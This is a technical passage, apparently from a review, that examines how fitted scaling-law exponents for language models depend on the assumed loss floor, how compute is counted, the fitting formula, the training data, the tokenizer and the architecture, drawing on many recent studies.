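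### The floor and the exponent move together

Measured losses say little about how much of the loss is floor and how much is still shrinking. Suppose that two runs on the compute-optimal frontier reach losses of 3.0 and 2.0, and that the second used 10,000 times as much compute. For any floor E below 2.0, a curve of the form E + K·C^(−γ) passes through both points if

γ = ln[(3.0 − E)/(2.0 − E)] / ln(10,000)

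| Assumed floor E | Compute exponent γ | Predicted loss at 100 times the first run's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 2.45 |
| 1.00 | 0.075 | 2.41 |
| 1.69 | 0.156 | 2.33 |
| 1.82 | 0.204 | 2.28 |

With a higher floor, the same drop from 3.0 to 2.0 removes a larger share of the loss above the floor, so the exponent has to be larger. A third run in the middle could distinguish these curves, but it would have to be precise, because the predictions for floors of 0 and 1.00 differ there by only 0.035 nats, or 1.4 percent of the loss.

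*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the losses of six models from Pythia, an openly released family in which each model was trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving the floor out of the fit changes the size exponent by nearly a factor of two and makes the mean squared error almost ten times larger.

Ferbach and colleagues trained models of 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters on FineWeb, a corpus of web text, with 20 tokens per parameter and the standard optimizer AdamW. They then fitted a single power law above a floor, repeating the fit with different upper limits on that floor. With a limit of 0.11, the fitted floor was 0.013 and the exponent was 0.048. A limit of 1.0 gave a floor of 0.372 and an exponent of 0.055, and a limit of 2.0 gave a floor of 0.885 and an exponent of 0.068. With their default limit, 95 percent of the lowest measured loss, the floor was 1.046 and the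 exponent was 0.074.

These results also suggest a problem with the fitting. An upper limit should matter only if the best floor lies above it. The limit of 2.0 and the default of about 2.4 are both well above 1.046, so they should have given the same answer. A limit of 1.0 should have produced a floor close to 1.0, not 0.372. The algorithm probably stopped early here too, in a region where very different floors fit about equally well. The trade-off between floor and exponent is real, but part of the range from 0.048 to 0.074 seems to come from the algorithm.

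Comparisons between exponents can be more robust than the exponents themselves. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares image-and-text models with and without a separate image-processing component. Lowering the assumed floor reduced every fitted exponent, but the models without the component had the higher exponent on the multimodal task at every floor tested, as long as both kinds of model shared the same floor.

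### Counting compute, and a curve that bends

Ferbach and colleagues also fitted the same losses with three ways of counting compute. The exponent was 0.065 when they left out the embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and 0.074 when they also counted the output layer. It was 0.069 when they counted the cost of attention (the step in which a transformer relates the tokens of a text to one another) instead of the output layer. When they fitted the losses without a floor, the three exponents were 0.043, 0.048 and 0.045.

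Given the models' dimensions, counting the output layer multiplies the compute of the smallest model by 3.7 and that of the largest by only 1.05. The same fall in loss then spans 3.7 orders of magnitude of compute instead of 4.3, which makes every slope about 15 percent steeper. This accounts for nearly all of the rise in the exponent from 0.065 to 0.074.

With the output layer counted, a single power law above a floor misses some curvature at both ends of the range. Ferbach and colleagues therefore fitted a broken power law:

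L = E + K₁·C^(−γ₁) + K₂·C^(−γ₂)

For AdamW, the fit with two power-law terms and a floor gave γ₁ = 0.211, γ₂ = 0.030 and a floor of 0.106. R², the share of the variation in loss that the fit explains, rose from 0.9971 to 0.99996. At the largest budget, the steep term contributes about 0.13 nats of a total loss of 2.5, and the gentle term contributes about 2.3. Halving the gentle term would take about 10 billion times the compute, so over any practical range it behaves much like a floor. This is why the fitted floor could drop so low. The gentle term's exponent was nearly the same for all five optimizers compared.

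The two exponents are uncertain, since another fit to the same AdamW runs in the same paper gives 0.191 and 0.027. How compute is counted matters even more. When the count leaves out the embeddings, a single power law above a floor fits as well as the broken one, with an R² of 0.9998 for both, and the steep exponent falls from 0.211 to 0.125. Much of the bend therefore seems to come from the output layer, which takes up most of the compute in the smallest models and little in the largest. The bend is real in that the output layer does use that compute, but it describes small models with large vocabularies and is weak evidence that exponents also change between large budgets.

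### A formula in which size and data interact

The Chinchilla form assumes that the benefit of extra parameters is the same however much data the model sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta tested this assumption in *Skaling* (2026) using the Farseer grid, 404 runs that another group had released in 2025. The grid covers 25 model sizes from 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 55 data budgets from 1 billion to 512 billion tokens.

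The test uses the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the benefit of extra parameters changes as data grows. It is zero in any formula that adds a function of N to a function of D, whatever the exponents. Videau and colleagues estimated it by fitting small polynomial surfaces to neighbouring runs, and found it nonzero across the whole grid and mostly negative. A negative value means that increasing parameters and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the two separate gains. The interaction is weak, since on logarithmic axes the benefit of extra parameters changes about ten times more steeply with model size than with data.

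Their formula, which they call the Skaling law, adds one constant, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla form. With E = 0 and β = 1 it is the joint formula that Kaplan and colleagues used, which also lets size and data interact. Any k between 0 and 1 makes the mixed derivative with respect to size and data negative, as observed.

The compute exponent of the new formula is easy to derive. For a fixed budget, raising the bracket to a positive power does not move its lowest point, so the best split between parameters and tokens has the same form as before. At that split the bracket falls as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). Raising it to the power k multiplies the exponent by k:

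γ = kαβ/(α+β)

Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to the Farseer grid and to SK-Grid, a set of 134 runs they trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted each grid twice, first to all the runs except those held back for testing, and then only to the edges of the grid, which are the smallest models at every amount of data and every model size at small amounts of data. The edges took about a tenth of the compute on Farseer and a fifth on SK-Grid. The values of γ in the table follow from the published constants.

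| Runs | Formula | α | β | k | E | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, full | Chinchilla | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.127 |
| Farseer, full | Skaling | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.072 |
| Farseer, edges | Chinchilla | 0.39 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.149 |
| Farseer, edges | Skaling | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.073 |
| SK-Grid, full | Chinchilla | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.162 |
| SK-Grid, full | Skaling | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.105 |
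| SK-Grid, edges | Chinchilla | 0.52 | 0.36 | 1 | 2.16 | 0.213 |
| SK-Grid, edges | Skaling | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.18 | 0.107 |

Fitted to the same runs, the new formula gives a compute exponent between a third and a half lower than the Chinchilla form does. It also gives an α of 0.73 on the full SK-Grid, compared with 0.34 for the Chinchilla form, so α measures different things in the two formulas. The new formula's γ hardly depends on which runs it is fitted to, whereas the Chinchilla form's γ rises by 17 percent on Farseer and 31 percent on SK-Grid when the fit uses only the low-compute edges.

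The lower exponents again come with lower floors. With k below 1, the reducible loss falls more slowly at large scale, so it can account for some of the flattening that the Chinchilla form must attribute to the floor. On Farseer the floor nearly disappears. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the loss could fall to zero. None of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how it divides between a floor and a slowly shrinking part.

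The stated uncertainties leave out most of the variation that comes from the fitting. Fitting the Chinchilla form to SK-Grid gives an α of 0.34 ± 0.01 on the full grid and 0.52 ± 0.00 on the edges. The error ranges cover only how much α varies when different random portions of the same set of runs are left out, not how much it changes with a different set.

In the fit that gave α = 0.52, the coefficient A is 10,000, the highest value that Videau and colleagues allowed. A larger A needs a larger α to produce the same loss, so without this limit α would probably have been even higher. The Skaling fit to the same edges also has A at its upper limit, 10 million, which may have helped to keep γ near 0.107. On Farseer, no coefficient came near its limit, and the new formula's γ was equally stable.

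The new formula predicted randomly held-out runs inside the grid with about half the average error of the old one (0.41 percent against 0.77 percent on Farseer, and 0.33 against 0.81 on SK-Grid), and it usually did better outside the grid as well. But on the reconstructed Chinchilla data, k was 0.77 and the two formulas were about equally accurate. Videau and colleagues suggest that the training recipe explains part of the difference, since badly chosen batch sizes and learning rates could hide the interaction. If so, both k and the γ calculated from it depend on the recipe.

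They also tried removing the floor, E, from the fit. Subtracting one run's loss from another's cancels E, so the other constants can be fitted to the differences and the floor worked out afterwards. This reduced most of the Chinchilla form's errors outside the fitted range but did not consistently help the Skaling law. Much of the Chinchilla form's error there therefore seems to come from its poorly determined floor.

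### How noisy the runs are

Two runs that differ only in their random starting values end with slightly different losses. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) put this variation at up to 4 percent of the loss. Their paper, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected training records for 485 published models and used them to fit more than 1,000 scaling laws.

Variation of that size would obscure many of the differences between published exponents. In the earlier example of two runs 10,000-fold apart in compute, if the loss floor is 1.69 and the larger run's loss of 2.0 is off by up to 4 percent in either direction, γ can fall anywhere from 0.132 to 0.189. An error of up to 0.4 percent narrows the range to 0.154 to 0.159.

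Random variation between runs in a single careful experiment is probably closer to the smaller figure. The Skaling law's average error on held-out runs in SK-Grid was 0.33 percent, which includes this variation, so the typical variation can't be much larger. The 4 percent is an upper figure for models of many kinds from many sources. Ferbach and colleagues used the same random seed for every run, so their experiment gives no estimate of the variation.

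Fitting many runs averages out some of the noise. Choshen and colleagues recommend at least five models of different sizes, and prefer adding another size to repeating a run with a new seed. They also found that fits were more accurate when they included losses from the middle of training, after roughly the first 10 billion tokens. Li and colleagues found that this sometimes made fits more stable, but not reliably. Using these losses also brings back the mismatched learning-rate schedules that Hoffmann and colleagues criticised in the Kaplan study.

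Choshen and colleagues found that all five constants of the Chinchilla form differed greatly across model families, but three combinations of them accounted for 99.49 percent of the variation. Log A rose almost linearly with α, and log B with β. This would be expected if the runs mainly determine the size of each term at the scales tested. A coefficient from one paper is therefore of little use with an exponent from another.

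### What papers leave out

Readers often can't check these choices. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 19 provide analysis code and 17 provide measured losses or trained models. Fifteen do not explain how they counted parameters or compute. Most of the papers that report the number of runs behind each fit used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained a model with more than two billion parameters. Most of the surveyed papers do not meaningfully test their formula.

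Li and colleagues also showed how much the omitted details can matter, using existing data and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimal ratio at large budgets was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. Using one fixed learning rate for every model, instead of the best one for each, greatly changed the fitted laws. They also advise against the common shortcut of taking logarithms and fitting a straight line, because it exaggerates the effect of errors at small values.

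For any reported exponent, a reader should look for the equation, the fitted floor and the rule for counting compute. It also helps to know the limits set on each constant, because a value exactly at its limit reflects the limit more than the runs. An error range is informative only if it covers different choices of runs and formula as well as random resampling. A good fit to the runs used is not enough, since the Chinchilla form has an R² of 0.995 on the Farseer grid and still has systematic errors at the corners. A better test is whether a formula fitted to low-compute runs correctly predicted a run that used much more compute.

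If a paper reports no floor, two measured losses on its frontier still give the average slope of the total loss between them, ln(L₁/L₂)/ln(C₂/C₁), without any assumption about the floor. This slope can be compared with another study's over the same range of compute if both used the same text and tokenizer.

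## Do the exponents change with the training data or the tokenizer?

When a laboratory changes only the training text, the compute exponent γ usually changes by 10 to 25 percent. Some of that change probably comes from the fitting, which has to estimate a different loss floor E for each text. The separate exponents α and β change much more than γ, which affects how a developer should split a compute budget between parameters and tokens. There is less evidence on tokenizers. Letting the vocabulary grow with the model can change an exponent, but measuring loss per byte instead of per token cannot.

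### Twenty-three versions of one web crawl

The largest experiment on training text comes mainly from Meta. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on 23 datasets, all derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Fourteen of the datasets were made with filters that remove offensive pages, then pages with debris such as placeholder text or stray code, and then split or thin the rest by PageRank (a score based on the links to a page), duplication or sentence length. For the other nine, a language model rewrote the pages as clean prose, question-and-answer pairs or textbook chapters. Some of these mix the rewritten text with the original.

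Ardalani and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla form to each dataset and concluded that changing the data shifts both the exponents and the coefficients. The table shows their fits for five filtered datasets. The first was filtered only by perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The last two each add a different processing step to the third.

| Training text | α | β | E | γ | Allocation exponent *a* |
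|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter only | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Offensive pages also removed | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Page debris also removed | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Then only pages with high PageRank | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Or exact duplicates removed | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The general formula near the start of the paper uses α as the exponent for the number of tokens and β for the number of parameters. The figures and the appendix use α for parameters and β for tokens, which is the usual convention and the one in the table.

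Across these rows α varies by a factor of 1.7 and β by a factor of 1.4, but γ by less than 1.3. The reason lies in the formula γ = αβ/(α+β). Differentiating its logarithm gives, for small changes,

proportional change in γ = *a* × (proportional change in α) + (1 − *a*) × (proportional change in β)

When *a* is 0.3, a 10 percent increase in α raises γ by only 3 percent, while the same increase in β raises it by 7 percent. Changes in α and β in opposite directions also offset each other. For example, removing offensive pages raised α by about 70 percent and lowered β by about 20 percent, and γ rose by about 5 percent.

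The allocation exponent depends on the ratio of β to α, so changes in the two do not cancel there. At the compute of Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the fits for these five datasets differ by a factor of up to 14 in the best number of parameters and up to 182 in the best ratio of tokens to parameters. These are long extrapolations, since Llama 3.1 used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while training the largest model in the filtering experiments on their largest token count would take about 2 × 10^21.

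Rewriting web pages raises the exponent by at most 14 percent. Pages rewritten as questions and answers have a γ of 0.18, and mixtures of these with ordinary web text have 0.19 to 0.20, while the ordinary web text used for comparison has 0.17 in the same set of fits. Filtered web text has a γ of only 0.10 to 0.13, so most of the difference between it and the rewritten datasets is also present between the two groups of natural text.

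The two groups came from different grids of runs. The filtering runs went up to 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, and the rewriting runs up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. The fitted floors also differ, lying between 1.4 and 1.5 in the rewriting fits and mostly below 0.8 in the filtering fits. A higher floor raises the fitted exponent, and longer training runs help locate the floor, so the grid is a more likely cause of the jump than the training text.

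### Are these shifts real?

The fitted constants appear to trade off against one another. Across the filtered datasets, the rank correlation is 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β. Choshen and colleagues found the same pairs correlated across model families. The fitted floors also suggest a trade-off. They are 0.05 and 1.35 for two filtered versions of one English web crawl, one of which keeps only pages with short sentences, and that difference is far too large for the filtering to explain easily.

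The paper also reports two sets of exponents for the same datasets. For the text filtered only by perplexity, an appendix on word frequencies gives α = 0.35, β = 0.25 and γ = 0.147, while the table above gives 0.26, 0.23 and 0.12. The two sets may come from different validation texts, but γ for this one dataset differs by about 20 percent between the appendix and the table, nearly as much as it varies across all five datasets in the table.

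Ardalani and colleagues tested the stability of their fits in another appendix. They paired each of the 23 training sets with 13 test texts and fitted the Chinchilla form to about 40 runs per pair. In 59 percent of the 299 pairs, the floor collapsed to less than 0.1. This was most common in pairs with few runs (82 percent of pairs with fewer than 30 runs, against 26 percent of those with more than 45) and on test text unlike web prose, such as code or academic papers. Even when the training and test text matched, the floor fell to zero unless the runs went above 2 billion parameters and 5 billion tokens.

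Ardalani and colleagues then added a penalty that pulls E toward a value calculated from word frequencies in the training and test text. The share of collapsed floors dropped to 3 percent. The datasets still had different exponents and kept roughly the same order from one test text to the next, so they concluded that the differences are real.

This is reasonable evidence that the data have some effect, but it is weaker than it looks. The same trained models produced the losses on all 13 test texts, so any quirk in the runs for one dataset would appear in all 13 sets of losses. The penalty also uses a different target for each training set, which can create differences between datasets. Across all 14 filtered datasets, the average rank correlation between test texts is only 0.46 for α and 0.32 for β. The correlations are higher for the rewritten datasets, at 0.76 and 0.91.

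The printed constants for filtered text also give strange losses. For 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, the constants for the text without page debris predict a loss of 7.7, while the Chinchilla formula predicts about 2.3. Uniform guessing among the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 11.8 nats. The fits may have used perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, as a perplexity of 7.7 corresponds to a more plausible loss of 2.0 nats. If so, the exponents describe how perplexity falls and should not be compared with the loss exponents of other studies. The comparison between filters would still be meaningful, but only for perplexity.

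The training recipe is another reason to be cautious about the absolute values of the exponents. Every model used the same learning rate and a batch of about one million tokens, so the shortest runs, of 100 million tokens, made only about 100 updates. Porian and colleagues found that small runs need much smaller batches, and raising the loss of short runs changes β. The recipe was the same for all 23 datasets, so it is more likely to shift all the exponents than to create differences between them.

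### Noise shifts the curve

The opposite view is that data quality acts like a discount on the number of tokens. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, give each corpus a quality score Q between 0 and 1 and write the data term of the loss as

B / (D^β · Q^q)

where q is a fitted constant. (They call it γ, but it has nothing to do with the compute exponent.) A worse corpus has a larger coefficient, B/Q^q, and the same β, so worse data shift the curve without changing its slope. The idea comes from statistics. If a fraction η of the labels in a yes-or-no classification task are flipped at random, D examples are worth only about D(1 − 2η)² clean ones. Flipping 10 percent of the labels then costs 36 percent of the data at every scale.

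Subramanyam and colleagues tested the formula on translation and ordinary language modelling by adding seven levels of noise to datasets of three sizes. They cite a 2022 study of machine translation by Bansal and colleagues, in which moderate noise shifted the loss curves but did not change the exponent. But the formula uses a single β for all noise levels, and three dataset sizes provide little evidence about whether β drifts.

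The disagreement with Ardalani and colleagues may arise partly because random noise wastes some tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, while a filter removes whole kinds of page and so changes what there is to learn. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from statistics of the text, and on such a theory a filter could change β. But one such statistic, how steeply word frequencies fall from common to rare tokens, does not account for the shifts. Ardalani and colleagues found that its correlation was −0.37 with α and almost exactly zero with β.

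### Comparing two corpora run by run

There is a more direct way to compare corpora. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained the same grid of 88 models on each of six corpora, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and up to 4.8 × 10^19 operations. They paired models that had the same size and had seen the same number of tokens, and plotted the loss on one corpus against the loss on another. The points closely followed a curve with two fitted constants, K and κ:

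L₁ − E₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ

E₀ and E₁ are the floors of the two corpora, taken from separate scaling-law fits. On the compute-optimal frontier of the first corpus the reducible loss is L₀ − E₀ = K₀·C^(−γ₀). Putting this into the formula gives

L₁ − E₁ = K·K₀^κ · C^(−κγ₀)

so γ₁ = κγ₀. The constant κ is therefore the ratio of the two compute exponents. If κ is 1, the corpora share an exponent and differ only in floor and coefficient.

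The table lists κ for each corpus relative to FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. The values of γ follow from the fitted α and β.

| Training corpus | Contents | E | κ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | educational web pages | 1.97 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| FineWeb | filtered web pages | 2.17 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| SlimPajama | mixed sources | 1.97 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| SmolLM Corpus | mixed sources | 1.53 | 1.01 | 0.22 |
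| ProofPile 2 | mathematics | 1.32 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| StarCoder | computer code | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.23 |

Over all pairs of corpora, κ ranges from 0.88 to 1.13, and both extremes come from comparing code with SlimPajama. The compute exponent is therefore about an eighth higher for pure code than for mixed text. If γ is 0.154 for ordinary text, it would be about 0.174 for code. The exponents for web corpora and general mixtures are within 3 percent of each other. The loss floors differ by more than a factor of two because code is much more predictable than prose.

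Comparing runs in pairs removes many of the differences that make exponents from different papers hard to compare. The runs on all six corpora used the same architecture, tokenizer, learning rate and batch size (524,288 tokens, as in the Kaplan study). Such a large batch probably raises the loss of the smallest runs and steepens the curve, which may help explain why γ is higher here than in the Chinchilla fits. This error affects all the corpora in roughly the same way, so it should mostly cancel in κ.

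Fitting one loss against another doesn't remove the uncertainty about the floors. The fitted law that maps FineWeb-Edu to code has κ = 1.10, and when the FineWeb-Edu loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5, it gives losses on code of 1.50 and 1.16. If the true floor for code were 0.80 instead of 0.85, the same four losses would give a κ of 0.99. The floors that Brandfonbrener and colleagues obtained by fitting the Chinchilla form differ from those in the table by up to 0.04, so a κ within a few percent of 1 is not good evidence that two exponents differ. Larger departures are probably real, because they found that a straight line, which amounts to setting κ to 1, extrapolated substantially worse. They also say that estimating the floors is fundamentally hard and suspect that this is usually why their fits fail.

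The law predicted losses well beyond the runs used to fit it. Models of 3.3 billion parameters, trained on each corpus with 20 times the largest fitted budget, had losses close to the curves. Another test used only eight runs on a new corpus and took the rest of the scaling law from an old one. This explained 98.6 to 99.1 percent of the variation in loss on the new corpus, almost as much as a fit to all 88 runs there. A fit to the eight runs alone explained between 45 and 97.5 percent. Most of the shape of a loss curve evidently carries over from one corpus to the next.

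The law also implies that the allocation exponent is the same for every corpus. L₁ rises whenever L₀ rises, so the model size that gives the lowest loss at a given budget on one corpus also gives the lowest loss on the other. In the fits behind the table, *a* lies between 0.50 and 0.52 for all six. Hoffmann and colleagues had earlier repeated their fixed-budget method on C4, a filtered web crawl, and on GitHub code, and found *a* to be about 0.51 and 0.49. Their check supports the same split for prose and code, but like any test of *a* alone, it could not have detected a change in γ.

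These results are hard to reconcile with the values of 0.30 to 0.48 that Ardalani and colleagues found. Brandfonbrener and colleagues got a lower *a* for code, 0.45, when they fitted the Chinchilla form, so the choice of formula can change *a* somewhat. It is less likely to lower *a* to 0.30. Poorly determined floors and untuned short runs seem better explanations for that value.

Experiments on the same corpus can also give very different exponents. Ferbach and colleagues trained on FineWeb too, and fitted a single power law above a floor. They found a γ of 0.074 and a floor of 1.05, whereas the fit in the table has a γ of 0.21 and a floor of 2.17. The differences between corpora within one experiment are small compared with this roughly threefold gap in γ.

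### The text used for testing

Ardalani and colleagues measured loss on the same test texts for every training set, and those texts usually differed from the training data. This is a sensible way to rank datasets, but the result isn't pretraining loss in the usual sense, and the choice of test text affects the exponent.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested models on HellaSwag, a set of questions about how a short passage continues, and related the losses of models trained on different corpora. Relative to FineWeb-Edu, κ was 0.95 to 1.05 for models trained on the other web corpora and mixtures, but 0.74 for models trained on mathematics or code. Training on code therefore gives a slightly higher exponent than training on educational web pages when each model is tested on its own kind of text, but a much lower one when both are tested on everyday prose.

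Exponents differ much less between similar kinds of prose. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 85 models on each of three corpora: openly licensed text, filtered web pages, and a mix of web pages and machine-rewritten text. They used 10^18 to 10^20 operations per model and tracked the ratio between each model's losses on two test texts. If each loss is a power law without a floor, the ratio is also a power law, and its exponent is the difference between the two total-loss exponents.

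One study compared written English from different countries with American English. For each tenfold increase in compute, the loss on Canadian English fell by 0.3 to 0.5 percent relative to the loss on American English, while the relative loss rose by 0.5 to 0.9 percent on Sri Lankan English and 0.3 to 0.8 percent on Nigerian English. These changes correspond to differences of at most 0.004 in the total-loss exponent, which is typically about 0.05. The direction of change for each country was the same on all three training corpora.

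Such a difference can arise even if the underlying exponents are the same. The total-loss exponent equals γ(L − E)/L, so at the same γ, it is lower for a text whose floor E is a larger share of its loss L. With γ at 0.154, raising that share by 2.6 percentage points lowers the exponent by 0.004.

The gaps were larger on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. For models trained on the corpus with rewritten text, loss on science and engineering questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 between 10^18 and 10^20 operations, an average total-loss exponent of 0.10. The same models' loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to about 1.61, an exponent of 0.15. Questions and answers are an unusual kind of text, and a model that starts far behind on a subject can improve quickly by learning the basics.

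Held and colleagues looked for differences between test texts, so their results do not give a pretraining exponent for each corpus. They have released all the models, and anyone could use them to fit γ for three very different corpora under a single training recipe.

### Exponents outside text

The range of exponents is wider when non-text data are included. Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, trained a transformer on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. A separate network first compressed each cell's 18,080 measurements into eight tokens, and the transformer learned to predict the next token in a sequence of cells of one type. Fitting the Chinchilla form gave α = 0.81, β = 0.57 and E = 2.90 nats, so γ is about 0.33, roughly twice the Chinchilla value for text.

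This study measures D in cells instead of tokens, but this does not affect the exponents because every cell has the same number of tokens. The difference from the exponents for text more likely comes from the data or the fit. The grid has only 22 runs, with at most 84 million parameters and a less than tenfold range in data size. The formula gives losses of about 3.33 and 2.96 at the grid's two extreme corners, so the fitted floor of 2.90 is just below the best runs. Based on those two losses alone, lowering the floor to 2.80 would reduce the exponent by about 40 percent.

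Sharipov and colleagues left four runs out of the fit, and the formula predicted the losses of those runs to within 0.5 percent. This is a useful check, though losses across the whole grid span only about 12 percent. The single-cell result casts doubt on γ having the same value for every kind of data a transformer can model, but the experiment is too small to determine the value for cells.

### Tokens, bytes and vocabularies

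A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts a text into fewer and longer tokens. Each token is then harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model has not become any worse. To compare tokenizers, researchers therefore convert the loss to bits per byte of text:

L_byte = L / (r · ln 2)

where r is the average number of bytes per token. With 4.5 bytes per token, a loss of 2.0 nats per token is 0.64 bits per byte. If all runs in a study use the same tokenizer on the same text, r is a constant, and the conversion, like one from nats to bits, leaves both the compute exponent and the total-loss exponent unchanged. Counting training data in bytes instead of tokens likewise changes B but leaves β alone.

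This invariance means that units cannot explain the oldest evidence of a tokenizer effect, the gap in fitted exponents that Hestness and colleagues found between character-level and word-level models. But their fits had no term for irreducible loss, so the two kinds of model may have had the same underlying exponent and different proportions of reducible loss.

The conversion is harmless only while the tokenizer stays the same. Suppose that a developer enlarges the vocabulary as models grow, so that r rises slowly with compute as C^ρ. Loss per token is then

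L = r · ln 2 · (E_byte + K_byte · C^(−γ))

The reducible part of the loss per token now falls with an exponent of γ − ρ, and the floor is no longer constant. If r rises from 4.0 to 4.3 bytes per token over a thousandfold increase in compute, ρ is about 0.01, which lowers an exponent of 0.154 to about 0.144. The floor per token rises by 7.5 percent, from the Chinchilla value of 1.69 to 1.82, and a fit that assumes a constant floor would treat that rise as a change in the exponent. Anyone who compares models with different vocabularies should therefore fit the loss per byte.

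Even when loss is measured in bits per byte, the exponent can differ depending on whether the vocabulary grows with model size or stays fixed. In *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained models with various vocabulary sizes and found that larger models do best with larger vocabularies. They predicted that Llama 2 70B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, would do best with at least 216,000.

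Each vocabulary size has its own curve of loss against compute, and the frontier is the lowest loss that any vocabulary size reaches at each compute budget. Each curve touches the frontier once, at the budget where its vocabulary size is best. Below that budget, the gap between the curve and the frontier shrinks as compute grows, so loss falls faster along the curve than along the frontier. Above it, the gap widens and loss falls more slowly. A study of small models with a large fixed vocabulary will therefore measure an exponent that is too high for a developer who adjusts the vocabulary, and a study of very large models with a small fixed vocabulary will measure one that is too low.

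The vocabulary can account for most of the parameters in the small models used in scaling studies. In the smallest model that Ardalani and colleagues trained, the input table and output layer for the 128,000-token vocabulary hold 84 percent of the parameters, compared with 12 percent in their 8-billion-parameter model. Much of the growth in parameters among the smaller models therefore comes from the vocabulary tables. Pearce and Song, and Porian and colleagues, showed how strongly this affects *a*, and it affects α in the same way. Because the tokenizer and models were the same for all 23 datasets, this effect is a reason to distrust the absolute exponents more than the differences between datasets.

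Only one experiment tested the tokenizer alongside the data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are models saved during and after training. They plotted each model's loss on one text against its loss on another and fitted the curve that Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proposed. They then changed one part of the training at a time and measured the area between the old and new curves, in bits per byte. The area was 0.22 when they changed the pretraining data, 0.01 when they replaced a 128,000-token vocabulary with one of about 50,000, and 0.02 for each change to the architecture, model size, context length or optimizer settings.

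The result is stronger evidence about how models generalise from one text to another than about the compute exponent. In this design κ is γ on the second text divided by γ on the first, for the same models, so a new tokenizer that raised both exponents by 20 percent would leave κ unchanged. Replacing the tokenizer could also change the loss a model reaches with a given budget and still leave every point on the same curve relating the two losses. The experiment therefore rules out a tokenizer effect that is strong on some texts and weak on others, but a general effect on γ is still possible. Most of the models trained for the study also had the same few sizes, the largest with 417 to 420 million parameters.

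Some published models with the smaller vocabulary did fall off the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is weight tying, where a model uses one table both to read tokens and to score the next one, but they had not tested this. Sharing the table halves the number of vocabulary parameters, so studies with and without weight tying also count N differently, which matters most for their smallest models.

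## Do the exponents change with the architecture or the optimizer?

The compute exponent γ rose when language models moved from recurrent networks to transformers, although the best measurements come from very small models. Later changes to the transformer and to the optimizer have mostly lowered the loss curve without making it steeper. A 2025 paper proves that an optimizer can improve an exponent in a simple model. In language models, the same group has so far found a sizeable saving in compute but hardly any change in the exponents.

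### Recurrent networks and transformers

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent networks, especially LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and compresses the earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can access each earlier token directly. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a text but worse on later ones. This helps explain the transformer's lower loss, but a lower loss could come from either a shifted curve or a steeper one.

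Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate exponent to each model family in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained one-layer LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and two kinds of transformer of 1.6 to 29 million, all on the web crawl C4 with the same tokenizer. The modern transformer uses components that are standard today, while the 2017-style one uses an older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule.

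For each family, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model widths and fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with size. They trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual number, so that its training curve would run past the compute-optimal point. They took the lower edge of a family's training curves as its frontier and fitted L − 1.9 = A·C^(−γ) to the points above 10^16 operations.

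| Model family | γ | Coefficient A | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 0.999 |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 0.998 |
| One-layer LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 0.980 |

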